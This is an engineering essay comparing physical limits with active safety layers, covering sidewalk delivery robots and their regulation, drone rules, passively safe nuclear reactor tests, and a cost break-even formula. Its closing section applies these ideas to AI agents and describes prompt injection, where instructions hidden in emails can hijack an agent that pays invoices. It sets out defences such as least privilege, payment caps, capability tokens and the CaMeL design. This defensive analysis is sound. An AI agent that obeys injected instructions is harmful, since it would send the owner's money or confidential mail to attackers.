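Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* states that the company's robots "travel at walking speed", but New Atlas gives the third generation a "motor-driven top speed" of 11 mph (18 km/h). That is about three and a half times walking pace, with about twelve times the kinetic energy. Streeter explains that the software lets the robot go quickly in open areas and slows it down near blind corners or crowds. This makes sense for deliveries, but it makes walking speed a software limit that depends on the robot detecting the corner or crowd first.

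The worst command could therefore drive a Serve robot at 11 mph. It could go faster on a slope if its brakes failed. A robot rolling freely down a ramp one metre high would reach about 4.4 m/s (10 mph) from gravity alone.

The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* quotes Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and safety, as saying the company's robots "can only go about 5 mph". His wording suggests a physical limit, but it would fit a software limit equally well. It is also unclear which kind of limit Starship's 6 km/h reflects. Either company could resolve this for its own robots by publishing the speed their motors reach on level ground without any software limit.

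### State limits on weight and speed

American motor vehicle codes do not cover sidewalk delivery robots, so each state sets its own limits, as Clamann, Podsiad and Cover (2023) explain in *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker*. The usual legal term for these robots is "personal delivery device". By 2020 most state laws capped their empty weight at 80 to 120 lb (36 to 54 kg), according to *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices*, but Virginia, North Carolina and Pennsylvania allowed 500 to 550 lb (227 to 249 kg).

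Speed limits on sidewalks vary less. Washington allows 6 mph, and Justia's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022) gives a limit of 7 mph. Missouri's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets 10 mph. Oklahoma's statute, as given in PocketLaw's *Personal delivery device*, sets the same limit and also requires a system that can bring the robot to a controlled stop. Pennsylvania and West Virginia allow 12 mph, which is a fast run for most people.

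State limits differ more in the kinetic energy they allow than in weight or speed alone. A robot at both of Washington's limits, 120 lb and 6 mph, has about 200 joules of kinetic energy. At Pennsylvania's limits of 550 lb and 12 mph, it has about 3,600 joules, or 18 times as much. Pittsburgh City Paper called Pennsylvania's law one of the least restrictive in the country and reported that pedestrian and accessibility advocates opposed it, as did unions such as the Teamsters.

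Most of these laws treat the robot as a pedestrian with fewer privileges. New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, for example, gives it a pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks and crossings but requires it to give way to people. The robot needs sensors to give way and to obey a speed limit lower than its motors can reach. The weight limit is the only one of these rules that an inspector can check while the robot is switched off.

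### Low-speed vehicles and drones

The United States has a federal class for small vehicles on public roads, called low-speed vehicles. A low-speed vehicle has four wheels, a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 lb (1,361 kg) and a top speed above 20 mph but no higher than 25 mph. It needs lights, mirrors, seat belts and a windscreen, but it does not have to pass the crash tests that apply to ordinary cars. The speed limits in the definition apply to what the vehicle can reach, so an ordinary car driven slowly does not qualify.

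Nuro, a Californian company, designed its R2 delivery pod for this class. The pod had no room for people, and in February 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exempted it from the requirements for mirrors and a windscreen and from part of the rule on reversing cameras. Nuro could build up to 5,000 pods over two years. The exemption left the speed limit in place, but a loaded R2 at 25 mph still had about 1,500 times the kinetic energy of a Starship robot, easily enough to kill a pedestrian, so Nuro still depended on sensors to prevent collisions.

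Drone rules come closer to limiting the injury itself. In the European Union, a class C0 drone must weigh less than 250 grams. A class C1 drone must either weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head if it hits them at terminal velocity. These alternatives are not equivalent, because a 900-gram drone flying at 19 m/s, the highest speed the class allows in level flight, has 162 joules of kinetic energy, though it would transmit only part of that if it broke or glanced off.

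The American rules for flying over people also have a first category for drones of up to 250 grams. Heavier drones can qualify for a second category if they would injure a person no more than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules), or for a third, with stricter operating conditions, if the figure is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). All three categories exclude drones with exposed rotors that could cut skin, a danger that an energy limit does not address.

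European rules also let drones fly closer to people when software limits their speed. Pilots of the heavier C2 drones normally have to stay 30 metres from people who are not involved in the flight. They may fly as close as five metres in a low-speed mode that caps the drone at 3 m/s, although the motors are just as powerful.

### The safety record

Starship Technologies has the most experience with sidewalk delivery robots. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (April 2026) reported that more than 3,000 robots had made 10 million deliveries, travelled 22 million kilometres and crossed roads about 200 million times. These totals show how much the robots have driven, but the company did not publish collision or injury counts with them. The robots cross roads 125,000 times a day, so an error rate of one in a million crossings would produce an error about every eight days. Most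 of these errors would harm nobody, because no vehicle would be coming.

Coco offered something closer to a rate after one of its robots shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026. Hansen called the crash the first collision "with a structure like this" in more than a million miles. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.03 and 5.6 per million miles. The figure also leaves out collisions with people, bicycles and cars.

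A Serve robot had shattered another Chicago shelter two days earlier. Security footage shows it rolling straight into the side panel. Glass is hard for cameras and laser scanners to detect, which may explain both crashes, but bus shelters don't move, so the companies could have put them on their maps. At these speeds the robots had enough energy to scatter broken glass across the sidewalk, and someone waiting inside could have been cut. Serve said it was reviewing the incident to make improvements.

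A woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship over an incident in autumn 2023, when she was working as a university car park attendant. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports her allegation that a robot knocked her down. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, gives her age as 73 and reports that she also alleges the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has ruled on her claims, but they are physically plausible, because the robot only has to push a person over for the fall to cause injury. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg adult drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, eleven times the kinetic energy of a loaded Starship robot at full speed.

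A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City says a robot made by Avride cut across his path in October 2025. He went over the handlebars and, he says, suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot's top speed is 8 km/h, according to 이 (2026) in *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, published in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. A cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together have about 1,100 joules of kinetic energy at 18 km/h, so most of the energy in the crash probably came from his own motion. Avride's website claimed that its robots never collide with people or obstacles. The company replied that it programs them to follow traffic rules strictly and could not say more because of the legal proceedings. According to Cortright (2026) in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, the cyclist also plans to sue Uber, for which the robot was making deliveries.

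### Roads where other vehicles bring the energy

In the autumn of 2026, a Starship robot delivering for Bolt entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply but still hit it. Up to nine passengers were injured when people standing in the bus fell, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. A 12-tonne bus at 40 km/h has about 740,000 joules of kinetic energy, some 15,000 times as much as the robot. The passengers were hurt because the driver tried to avoid the robot, so making it lighter would not have helped them.

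Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed darkness and an illuminated billboard behind the traffic lights. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that the pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position. Aaviksoo added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross.

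Andrei Novikov of the transport company told ERR News that the robot had "fled". Aaviksoo denied this and said it had stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted support staff so that it could leave the road. These robots most resemble self-driving cars at crossings, where they have to read a signal and judge traffic that moves much faster than they do. Their low speed adds to the risk because they spend longer in the road. At 6 km/h, a robot takes six seconds to cross ten metres.

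### Blocked sidewalks and parts at eye level

A stopped robot can't hit anyone, but it can block people's way. Starship's robot is 57 cm wide, so on a 1.2-metre sidewalk it leaves 63 cm, which is too narrow for many wheelchairs. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described getting stuck in the road because a Starship robot was waiting on the ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk. The robot's designers consider waiting safe, but in this case it left her exposed to traffic.

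A robot's size also creates dangers that are not reflected in its energy. The Starship robot's body is only 57 cm high, so a person looking ahead may trip over it. Its flag makes it easier to see but raises its total height to 1.19 metres, which puts a thin pole at about the eye level of an adult in a wheelchair, or the height of a six-year-old. Streeter writes that Serve follows American accessibility guidance on height to help people with impaired vision, and that it uses flags in certain markets.

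All of these problems become more frequent as fleets grow. Serve had about 2,050 robots in 44 cities in early 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). If each robot drove ten miles a day and hit a structure once per million miles, a fleet of 2,000 would have a crash about every 50 days, and a fleet of twenty would have one in almost fourteen years.

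Robots in a fleet can also fail together from a common cause. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk in Chicago at the end of August 2026. Coco said a deployment error had made several of them change route at the same moment as they left their station.

Low mass and speed also don't protect privacy. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reported two class actions that accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data. Using fewer or less capable cameras would reduce data collection but also limit a robot's view of the road.

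### The dispute over permits in Chicago

Chicago licensed Coco in November 2024, and Serve started there in September 2025. The city is testing whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to its transport department, quoted in CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

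When the companies wanted to expand to all of Chicago's 1st Ward, alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents. Nearly 84% of more than 750 respondents strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. Annoyed people are more likely to answer a survey like this, so the figure probably overstates the opposition. La Spata blocked the expansion, and Coco said it would stay within its existing area. San Francisco had already restricted the number and location of delivery robots after complaints about congestion and accessibility.

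Serve points out that drivers killed 7,148 American pedestrians in 2024 and that replacing car trips with robots could make cities safer, but this benefit depends on the robots replacing cars. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that Serve's Yariel Diaz argued that the robots are an option for customers and suit trips of up to a mile and a half, which are not worth a human driver's time. His argument weakens the company's safety case, because if the robots replace couriers on foot or deliveries that nobody would have driven, they add traffic to the sidewalk without taking any off the road.

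### How the limits have moved

Virginia's first delivery-robot law, in 2017, limited robots to 50 lb, and three years later the state raised the limit to 500 lb. Companies have helped shape such laws. The Science Museum Group notes that Starship was actively involved in developing legislation in Europe and North America. West Virginia's statute lets robots drive at up to 20 mph on roads and also stops local authorities from restricting their hours or zones in ways that conflict with state law.

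The robots have become faster as well. Serve's first model had a top speed of 6 mph. Electrek reports that the top speed later rose from 7 mph to 11 mph and that the newest robot can stop 40% more quickly, although Serve describes the 40% on its website as an improvement in reaction time. Even if the new brakes cut the braking distance from any given speed by 40%, the robot would need about 1.5 times the distance to brake from 11 mph that its predecessor needed from 7 mph. Serve says the higher speed allows more deliveries and lowers their cost.

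In 2025 the delivery company DoorDash introduced Dot, a robot for roads, bicycle lanes and sidewalks with a top speed of 20 mph, according to Fortune (2025). At full speed, Dot has about 29 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a Starship robot, and it would need about 8 metres to stop when braking at 0.5 g. A robot that uses both roads and sidewalks needs motors fast enough for the road, so on the sidewalk only software keeps it slow. West Virginia permits this arrangement, with speed limits of 20 mph on the road and 12 mph on the sidewalk.

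In 2022 Nuro announced a successor to the R2 with a top speed of 45 mph, too fast to qualify as a low-speed vehicle, and added an external airbag to protect pedestrians. It later turned to licensing its driving software to other companies, including for robotaxis, which are ordinary cars with the mass and speed that the R2 was designed to avoid.

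## When a physical limit is better than an active layer

Serve Robotics and Nuro both moved to faster vehicles, giving up part of a physical limit and relying more on sensors and software. Whether this change makes a machine more dangerous depends on how often the active layer fails and how much harm each failure causes.

### The break-even point

Suppose an active layer fails on a fraction p of demands, and each failure causes the full harm H. The average harm per demand is then pH. A physical limit allows a smaller harm h on every demand, because nothing steps in to prevent it. On average, the limit is better when

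h < pH

If a machine can do $10 million of damage and its active layer fails once in 1,000 demands, the average damage is $10,000 per demand. A redesign that capped the damage at $50,000 but had no active layer would average five times as much. But if the layer fails ten times as often as its designers believe, the original machine averages $100,000 per demand, twice as much as the redesign.

| Protection | Average damage if p = 0.001 | Average damage if p = 0.01 |
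|---|---|---|
| Active layer only | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Physical limit only | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $50 | $500 |

With both measures, the layer prevents even the smaller harm on most demands, and the average harm is ph. The table leaves out the cost of each measure.

The break-even value of p is h/H, here 0.005. This is in the middle of the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, so a trip could meet SIL 2 and still be the worse choice. For designers who consider p equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, the average is 0.0055, which is above break-even and so favors the limit. Even a 10% chance that p is ten times higher than estimated nearly doubles the trip's expected harm.

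Engineers can also measure h much more easily than p. Lens and von Stryk measured how hard their BioRob arm hits by driving it into a force plate. But to be 95% confident that a layer fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers would need to see about 3,000 in a row without a failure.

Average cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive a single large loss. Over 1,000 demands, a layer with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of failing at least once. A company that could pay $50,000 many times but could not survive a single $10 million loss might reasonably prefer the limit, even where the layer costs less on average.

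### Reactors that lose power as they heat up

Nuclear reactors are a good test of safety without an active layer, because engineers have disabled protective systems on real reactors and recorded what happened. Each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and power stays constant when each fission leads to exactly one more on average. Reactivity measures the departure from this balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. With negative temperature feedback, heating the core lowers its reactivity, so a rise in power tends to stop itself.

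The TRIGA research reactor relies on this effect. General Atomics (2026), the company that developed it, traces the idea to the physicist Edward Teller, who wanted a reactor whose safety depended on the laws of physics rather than on engineering. Freeman Dyson and Ted Taylor came up with a fuel of uranium and zirconium hydride. The hydrogen slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen atoms vibrate more and speed some neutrons up again. The uranium and hydrogen are in the same fuel rod, so the feedback is almost immediate.

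Operators can demonstrate this by causing a power surge. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they start at 10 to 300 watts and use compressed air to fire a control rod out of the core in a fraction of a second. Power climbs steeply until the hot fuel has cancelled the added reactivity. According to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*, the 1958 prototype, which normally ran at no more than 0.25 MW, could pulse to over 1,000 MW and return to a safe level within milliseconds.

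A simple model gives the temperature. Let Δk be the reactivity added beyond the point at which power begins to surge within milliseconds, and α the reactivity lost per degree of heating. Power peaks when the fuel has warmed by Δk/α. It then takes time to fall, and the fuel warms by the same amount again, so the total rise is

ΔT = 2Δk/α

With Δk at 0.007 and α at 0.00005 per degree, the fuel warms by an average of 280 °C. If the hottest spot warms 3.7 times as much, it goes from 20 °C to about 1,060 °C, just below a safety limit of 1,100 °C. With Δk at 0.01, the hottest spot would reach 1,500 °C. The feedback therefore protects the fuel only from surges below a certain size, so designers also have to limit how much reactivity a rod or an experiment can add.

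### The EBR-II tests of 1986

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho was a sodium-cooled reactor that produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. On 3 April 1986, its engineers removed its cooling twice, each time while it was running at full power. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that the reactor shut down both times without a scram (an emergency insertion of the control rods) and without damage to the core or the plant.

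In the first test, the engineers switched off the coolant pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. They had bypassed the trips that normally scram the reactor when flow falls. As the core heated up, its materials expanded, more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died down. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds, then dropped.

In the second test, operators blocked the flow that carried heat to the steam generator. The chain reaction had stopped by the time the sodium entering the core was about 42 °C warmer. A short calculation gives the same figure. EBR-II's core gained 0.30 "dollars" of reactivity as its power fell from full to zero. Each degree of warming at the inlet removed about 0.0072 dollars, so cancelling the gain took 0.30/0.0072, or about 42, degrees.

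Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* states that operators deliberately disabled the shutdown systems. Planchon and colleagues' own account is more qualified. For the first test, they installed a special trip that would have scrammed the reactor if a fuel assembly became too hot. For the second, they left the normal trips on, but the reactor cooled too quickly to set them off. The demonstration is still convincing because no active layer shut the reactor down, but the engineers did not rely on physics alone to protect it.

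The first result also depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. For a loss of flow at full power, the team predicted a peak fuel cladding temperature, allowing for uncertainty, of 604 °C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, 652 to 672 °C for 300 seconds, and 802 °C for 95 seconds. The usual limit for such an event was 715 °C, so the team had to heat fuel in a furnace and in the reactor to show it could withstand higher temperatures. They had also upgraded the pump controls because the old ones would have let the pumps stop too soon.

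The laboratory compares the test to the failures behind the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The comparison with Three Mile Island is reasonable, but the Chernobyl accident began with a power surge. If a control rod had moved out of EBR-II's core during the loss-of-flow test, it could have overwhelmed the feedback, so the engineers cut power to the rod motors beforehand.

### Pebble-bed reactors

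China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, has two reactor modules that heat helium to 750 °C. Its fuel consists of graphite balls 6 cm across, each containing thousands of coated uranium particles. In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested one module and then the other at 200 MW of heat. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German reactor safety research organisation GRS, lists each module's capacity as 250 MW.

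NucNet, a nuclear news agency, describes a test of the plant's cooling over two days. The engineers switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* quotes the researchers' statement in the journal *Joule* that no powered system cooled the modules. Heat left the core by conduction, radiation and natural convection.

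This works mainly because the reactor has a low power density. The HTR-PM produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre of core, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor. If decay heat starts at 6% of full power, each cubic metre has to get rid of about 0.2 MW just after shutdown, compared with nearly 6 MW in the water-cooled reactor. The fuel can also withstand about 1,620 °C.

GRS points out that the loss of power triggered a scram, so the test mainly concerned the removal of decay heat. In March 2024, Japanese engineers tested a smaller reactor, the HTTR, without a scram. They stopped all the gas circulators at the full power of 30 MW and kept the control rods from entering the core. Within 15 minutes power had fallen almost to zero, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State and Can Cool* (2025).

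About 14 hours later, power rose again because the core had cooled, which raised its reactivity, and because there was less xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Power settled at about 1.2% of full power, or 0.36 MW, and according to JAEA's analysis the fuel settled at about 800 °C, half the design limit. Feedback alone kept the reactor safe, but it did not end the chain reaction. The HTTR also has a cooling system around the reactor vessel. JAEA lists a 2022 test with both this system and the circulators off, but at only 9 MW.

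### Other accidents, cost and scale

A reactor that survives a loss of cooling can still have other accidents. In the HTR-PM, the water and steam are at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leaking steam generator could let water into the core. GRS warns that this would raise the reactivity, corrode the graphite and open the safety valves. Air could also damage the core, although a large amount would probably enter early in an accident only if there were two leaks at once. Unlike a conventional reactor's building, the HTR-PM's is not pressure-tight, so containing radioactive material depends heavily on the coating of the fuel particles. The tests also do not make it easier to dismantle the plant or dispose of its radioactive graphite.

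The low power density also raises the cost of electricity. Power Magazine reports the researchers' own estimate that HTR-PM electricity costs about 20% more than electricity from commercial pressurised-water plants. They expect mass production to close the gap, which is possible but unproven.

Passive cooling becomes harder in a larger core. A reactor twice as large in every dimension, with the same power density, would produce eight times as much heat but have only four times the surface through which to lose it. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, therefore puts the usual limit for this type of module at about 200 MW of heat and recommends connecting several modules to build a larger plant. The HTR-PM test was a large step up from earlier tests of this kind of cooling, which used reactors of no more than 45 MW (The Chemical Engineer, *Chinese nuclear reactor completes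 world-first passive cooling test*). But its result does not carry over to a big pressurised-water reactor, which produces over 3,000 MW of heat.

TRIGA reactors are smaller still. General Atomics' *TRIGA® History* counts 66 facilities in 24 countries, with steady powers from 20 kilowatts to 16 MW. The company credits the fuel for the reactors' "unblemished safety record". The fuel is probably much of the reason, but a small reactor also has less decay heat to remove.

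### Inherent and passive safety

The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) uses "inherent" more strictly than most engineers do. A plant is inherently safe against a hazard only if its designers have eliminated that hazard, so that no failure or change can bring it back. A plant that contains nothing combustible, for example, is inherently safe against fire. The definition draws on Kletz's work in the chemical industry, but Kletz also counted reducing a hazard as an improvement.

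By this standard, no practical power reactor is inherently safe as a whole, because fission always leaves radioactive products that give off heat. The IAEA advises against using the phrase "inherently safe" without naming the hazard. GRS follows this advice and calls the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics. EBR-II's feedback would not meet the strict definition even for power surges, because a moving control rod could overcome it.

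Passive safety leaves the hazard in place and controls it without outside power, signals or forces. The IAEA divides it into four categories:

| Category | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The cladding around the fuel |
| B | Only fluids | Cooling by natural circulation |
| C | Mechanical parts, without an outside signal | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Passive equipment, after an outside signal | Control rods that fall when a trip releases them |

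During the HTR-PM's tests, heat escaped naturally (category B) and a signal released the shutdown rods (category D). Category D is only partly passive, because something still has to detect the danger. The other categories can also fail. A pipe can break or corrode, and the IAEA also mentions wilful human interference. The IAEA chose not to define passive safety by reliability, because a poorly made passive component can be less reliable than a well-maintained active one.

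### Conditions that decide the choice

The break-even formula needs a value for p, but the calculated value often leaves out the circumstances in which the layer would fail.

An active layer can't prevent harm if the danger develops faster than the layer can respond. A TRIGA pulse is over in milliseconds, much less time than a control rod needs to fall into the core. Similarly, a hard blow to the head ends before a collision reflex can respond. In both cases p is close to 1, however reliable the components are. When cooling fails in the HTR-PM, by contrast, the core heats slowly enough for people to intervene.

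The layer may also face a danger that nobody listed. Suppose 1 demand in 50 comes from a cause that the layer cannot detect. Even if the layer works perfectly the rest of the time, its overall p is at least 0.02. In the $10 million example, that means an average loss of at least $200,000, four times the loss with the limit. A limit can cover many causes. EBR-II's engineers simulated the worst effect of many faults in pumps, valves and controllers by completely blocking the flow to the steam generator. But the limit has to apply to the right hazard. Low power density, for example, does not keep water out of the core.

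Shared failures also raise p, since layers that depend on the same power supply can fail together. The EBR-II team found that a site-wide power loss was the only likely single cause that would stop both main pumps rapidly. Thermal expansion does not need electricity, so the same power loss cannot disable it.

An attacker who can switch off the layer and then create the demand makes p equal to 1. The average loss in the example becomes $10 million, while the physical limit still holds it to $50,000. To get past that limit, the attacker would have to alter the machine itself, usually in person and with tools.

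Over decades, upkeep becomes part of the comparison. Companies and universities built about 60 TRIGA reactors in the first two decades, according to the IAEA's *History, Development and Future of TRIGA Research Reactors* (2016). Their owners have since had to replace ageing parts and phase out controls based on vacuum tubes, and many of the experts who started the reactors have retired. The fuel's temperature feedback also weakens as the fuel burns up, by roughly a quarter at 200 °C, and safety calculations have to allow for this. Owners still have to inspect the fuel and the tank, but the feedback itself needs no spare parts.

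The cost of a limit, in money or lost performance, can outweigh all this. The owner pays it every day, whereas the benefit comes only on demand. If a limit costs C a year and there are D demands a year, it is worth having instead of an active layer when

D(pH − h) > C

This ignores the cost of the active layer, which would count in the limit's favour. With p at 0.01 and one demand a year, the limit in the example saves $50,000 a year. With one demand every twenty years, it saves only $2,500 a year, so a small loss of performance would make the active layer the better choice.

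Sometimes the property that makes a device useful also makes it dangerous. A knife too blunt to cut a finger would not cut a carrot well. Any limit that leaves the knife useful leaves h close to H, so the limit is better only if the active layer fails nearly every time. Only a guard or a reflex can then protect the user while leaving the knife useful. Power reactors have a similar problem, because the fission that produces useful heat also creates the radioactive products.

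### When a limit leads to a riskier choice

A limit can increase harm if it makes people choose something more dangerous. Suppose a fast delivery robot with good sensors causes an average of $2 of harm per trip, a slow one causes $1, and a car causes $20. If a share s of customers find the slow robot useless and drive instead, the average harm per trip becomes (1 − s) + 20s dollars, which exceeds $2 once s is greater than 1/19, or about 5%. If the extra cost of a reactor like the HTR-PM led a utility to keep burning coal, the pollution could easily do more harm than the safer design would have prevented.

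People may also defeat a limit that gets in their way, as one operator did by tying two hoses together to reach high-pressure nitrogen. An active layer can interfere less because it acts only when something is wrong. The IAEA notes that active designs with variable controls can carry out safety functions much more precisely, which may be especially useful when operators are managing an accident. Operators cannot, for example, make temperature feedback cool one part of a plant first.

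This is a good argument for active layers, but it depends on what people would do instead of using the limited machine. That prediction often comes from the company that would have to pay for the limit, which has an interest in finding that customers would leave. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that people would switch before accepting a faster or stronger machine.

### Limiting first and guarding what remains

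Designers rarely have to choose only one method. They usually reduce the hazard as far as the machine's purpose allows and then guard against what is left, which is also the order in ISO 12100. Planchon and colleagues suggest the same approach for reactors, where natural feedback would handle the equipment failures that engineers expect and scrams would become a much simpler backup.

A smaller hazard also makes the active layer easier to build. If the owner of the $10 million machine accepts an average loss of $100 per demand, a layer on its own can fail at most once in 100,000 demands, which is the strictest end of SIL 4. If a physical limit caps the damage at $50,000, the layer can fail once in 500 demands, and SIL 2 can be enough. Some limits give the layer more time to act. The HTR-PM's low power density lets its staff respond over hours, and a slow robot has more time to detect an obstacle.

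The combination works only while both parts stay in place. A company with good sensors will be tempted to raise the speed limit, as sidewalk robot companies have done. Doubling a robot's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and may also raise p. If harm is proportional to energy and p doubles, the average harm per demand becomes eight times as large.

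## Taking capabilities away from software

A program has no mass or speed to reduce, but its designers can make it less dangerous by limiting what it has learned or what it can access, such as a bank account. Engineers developed the principles of inherent safety for physical systems, and about ten years ago researchers began applying them to software that learns from data.

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A bridge that can carry twice its heaviest expected load has a safety reserve, and a train that stops when the driver lets go of the handle fails safely. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) had already called inherently safe design the recommended first step. For example, he preferred fireproof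 materials to flammable ones that someone has to keep cool.

Hansson also argued that engineers have to deal with uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, as well as risk, where they are known. He would fit lifeboats to a ship even if a calculation showed that it was practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would waste money, because the calculation might be wrong. He names complex new software as an example where failure probabilities are hard to determine. Without a value for p, designers cannot tell whether an active layer is good enough, but they can often list the worst things a program could do with the access it has.

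Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applies the four groups to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. His example of inherent safety is an airship without hydrogen. For programs that decide on loans or diagnose patients, he suggests using models simple enough for people to read and leaving out information that has no causal link to the outcome. People could then find and remove a rule that reflected only a quirk of the training data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining a complex model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

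These measures remove a source of error but leave the program with the same power to do harm. A loan model that anyone can read could still turn down every applicant. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes inherently safe AI as far off and concentrates on failing safely and on safety margins. Large language models have made Varshney's version harder still to achieve, since nobody can read their billions of numbers as a set of rules. Much recent work instead restricts a system's access or knowledge, so that it can do less damage when its decisions are wrong.

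### An agent that handles email and payments

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are programs it can call to do things such as send an email or make a payment. Suppose a small company uses an agent to find invoices in its inbox and pay them. A major danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Kletz's principles for chemical plants suggest several ways to limit the damage.

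| Principle | Change to the agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensification | Access to the invoice folder only, without permission to delete | The mail server |
| Substitution | Read-only access to the bank account, so that a person has to make the payments | The bank's server |
| Attenuation | At most $500 per payment and five payments a day | The bank's server, or the balance of a prepaid account |
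| Simplification | No web browser, file storage or password tool | The absence of any connection to them |

Agents often have more permissions than a task requires. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested an email agent that could read, search, send and delete messages in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). An agent that only looks for invoices needs only to read and search. If it has no permission to delete, no wording in an email can make it empty the mailbox. The mail server still has to refuse the request, so this is not a physical limit. But the server only has to compare the agent's credential with a list of permissions, which is much easier than working out whether a request is part of an attack.

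Read-only access prevents the agent from changing anything, but not from leaking what it reads. An agent that can read confidential emails and send messages to any address could forward them to a stranger. If it has to send email, the company can set the mail server to deliver its messages only to approved addresses.

With the caps in the table, an attacker who controlled the agent could take $2,500 a day, or $17,500 if nobody checked the account for a week. A prepaid account holding $3,000 would limit the loss to $3,000 however long the theft went unnoticed, provided the account did not refill automatically. A smaller tank in a chemical plant limits the size of a leak in the same way.

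Where the company sets the cap also matters. If the agent's instructions tell it never to pay more than $500, the cap is only a procedural safeguard, and an injected instruction may override it. A cap in the agent's own code is stronger, unless the agent can edit that code. A cap at the bank holds whatever the agent does, as long as the agent has no credential that can raise it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' banking tests, one agent had a tool that could change the account password. Removing such a tool also protects the other limits.

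The simplest design may have no language model. A company that pays the same twelve suppliers the same amounts every month can use standing orders, which no email can alter. An agent is more useful when the amounts and suppliers vary, but attackers exploit that flexibility. Limits on the agent also block some legitimate payments, such as an urgent $700 bill when the cap is $500.

### Least privilege and capability-based security

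The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the permissions its task requires. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, cite a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder for the principle. Many computers apply it poorly. They give a program all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a program for resizing photos may be able to delete tax records.

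Capability-based security makes permissions narrower. A capability here is a token that programs cannot forge, and it identifies one object and the actions its holder may perform on it. The photo program would receive a token for only one picture. If an attacker took over the program and ordered it to delete the tax records, it would lack the token needed to make that request. The operating system or server that issues the tokens enforces the limit.

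The agent can still misuse the tokens it holds. If it has a token for making payments, an attacker can try to trick it into paying a false invoice. Narrow permissions reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but they do not ensure that the agent uses its remaining permissions as its owner intended.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

A classifier, a program trained to recognise attacks, can help protect the remaining permissions by screening everything that reaches the agent. This is an active layer, and an attacker needs only one wording that it fails to recognise. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes limiting the agent instead, so that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. This rules out agents that can do anything a user might ask, which according to the paper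 are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads the request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
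2. An interpreter runs this program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools of its own.
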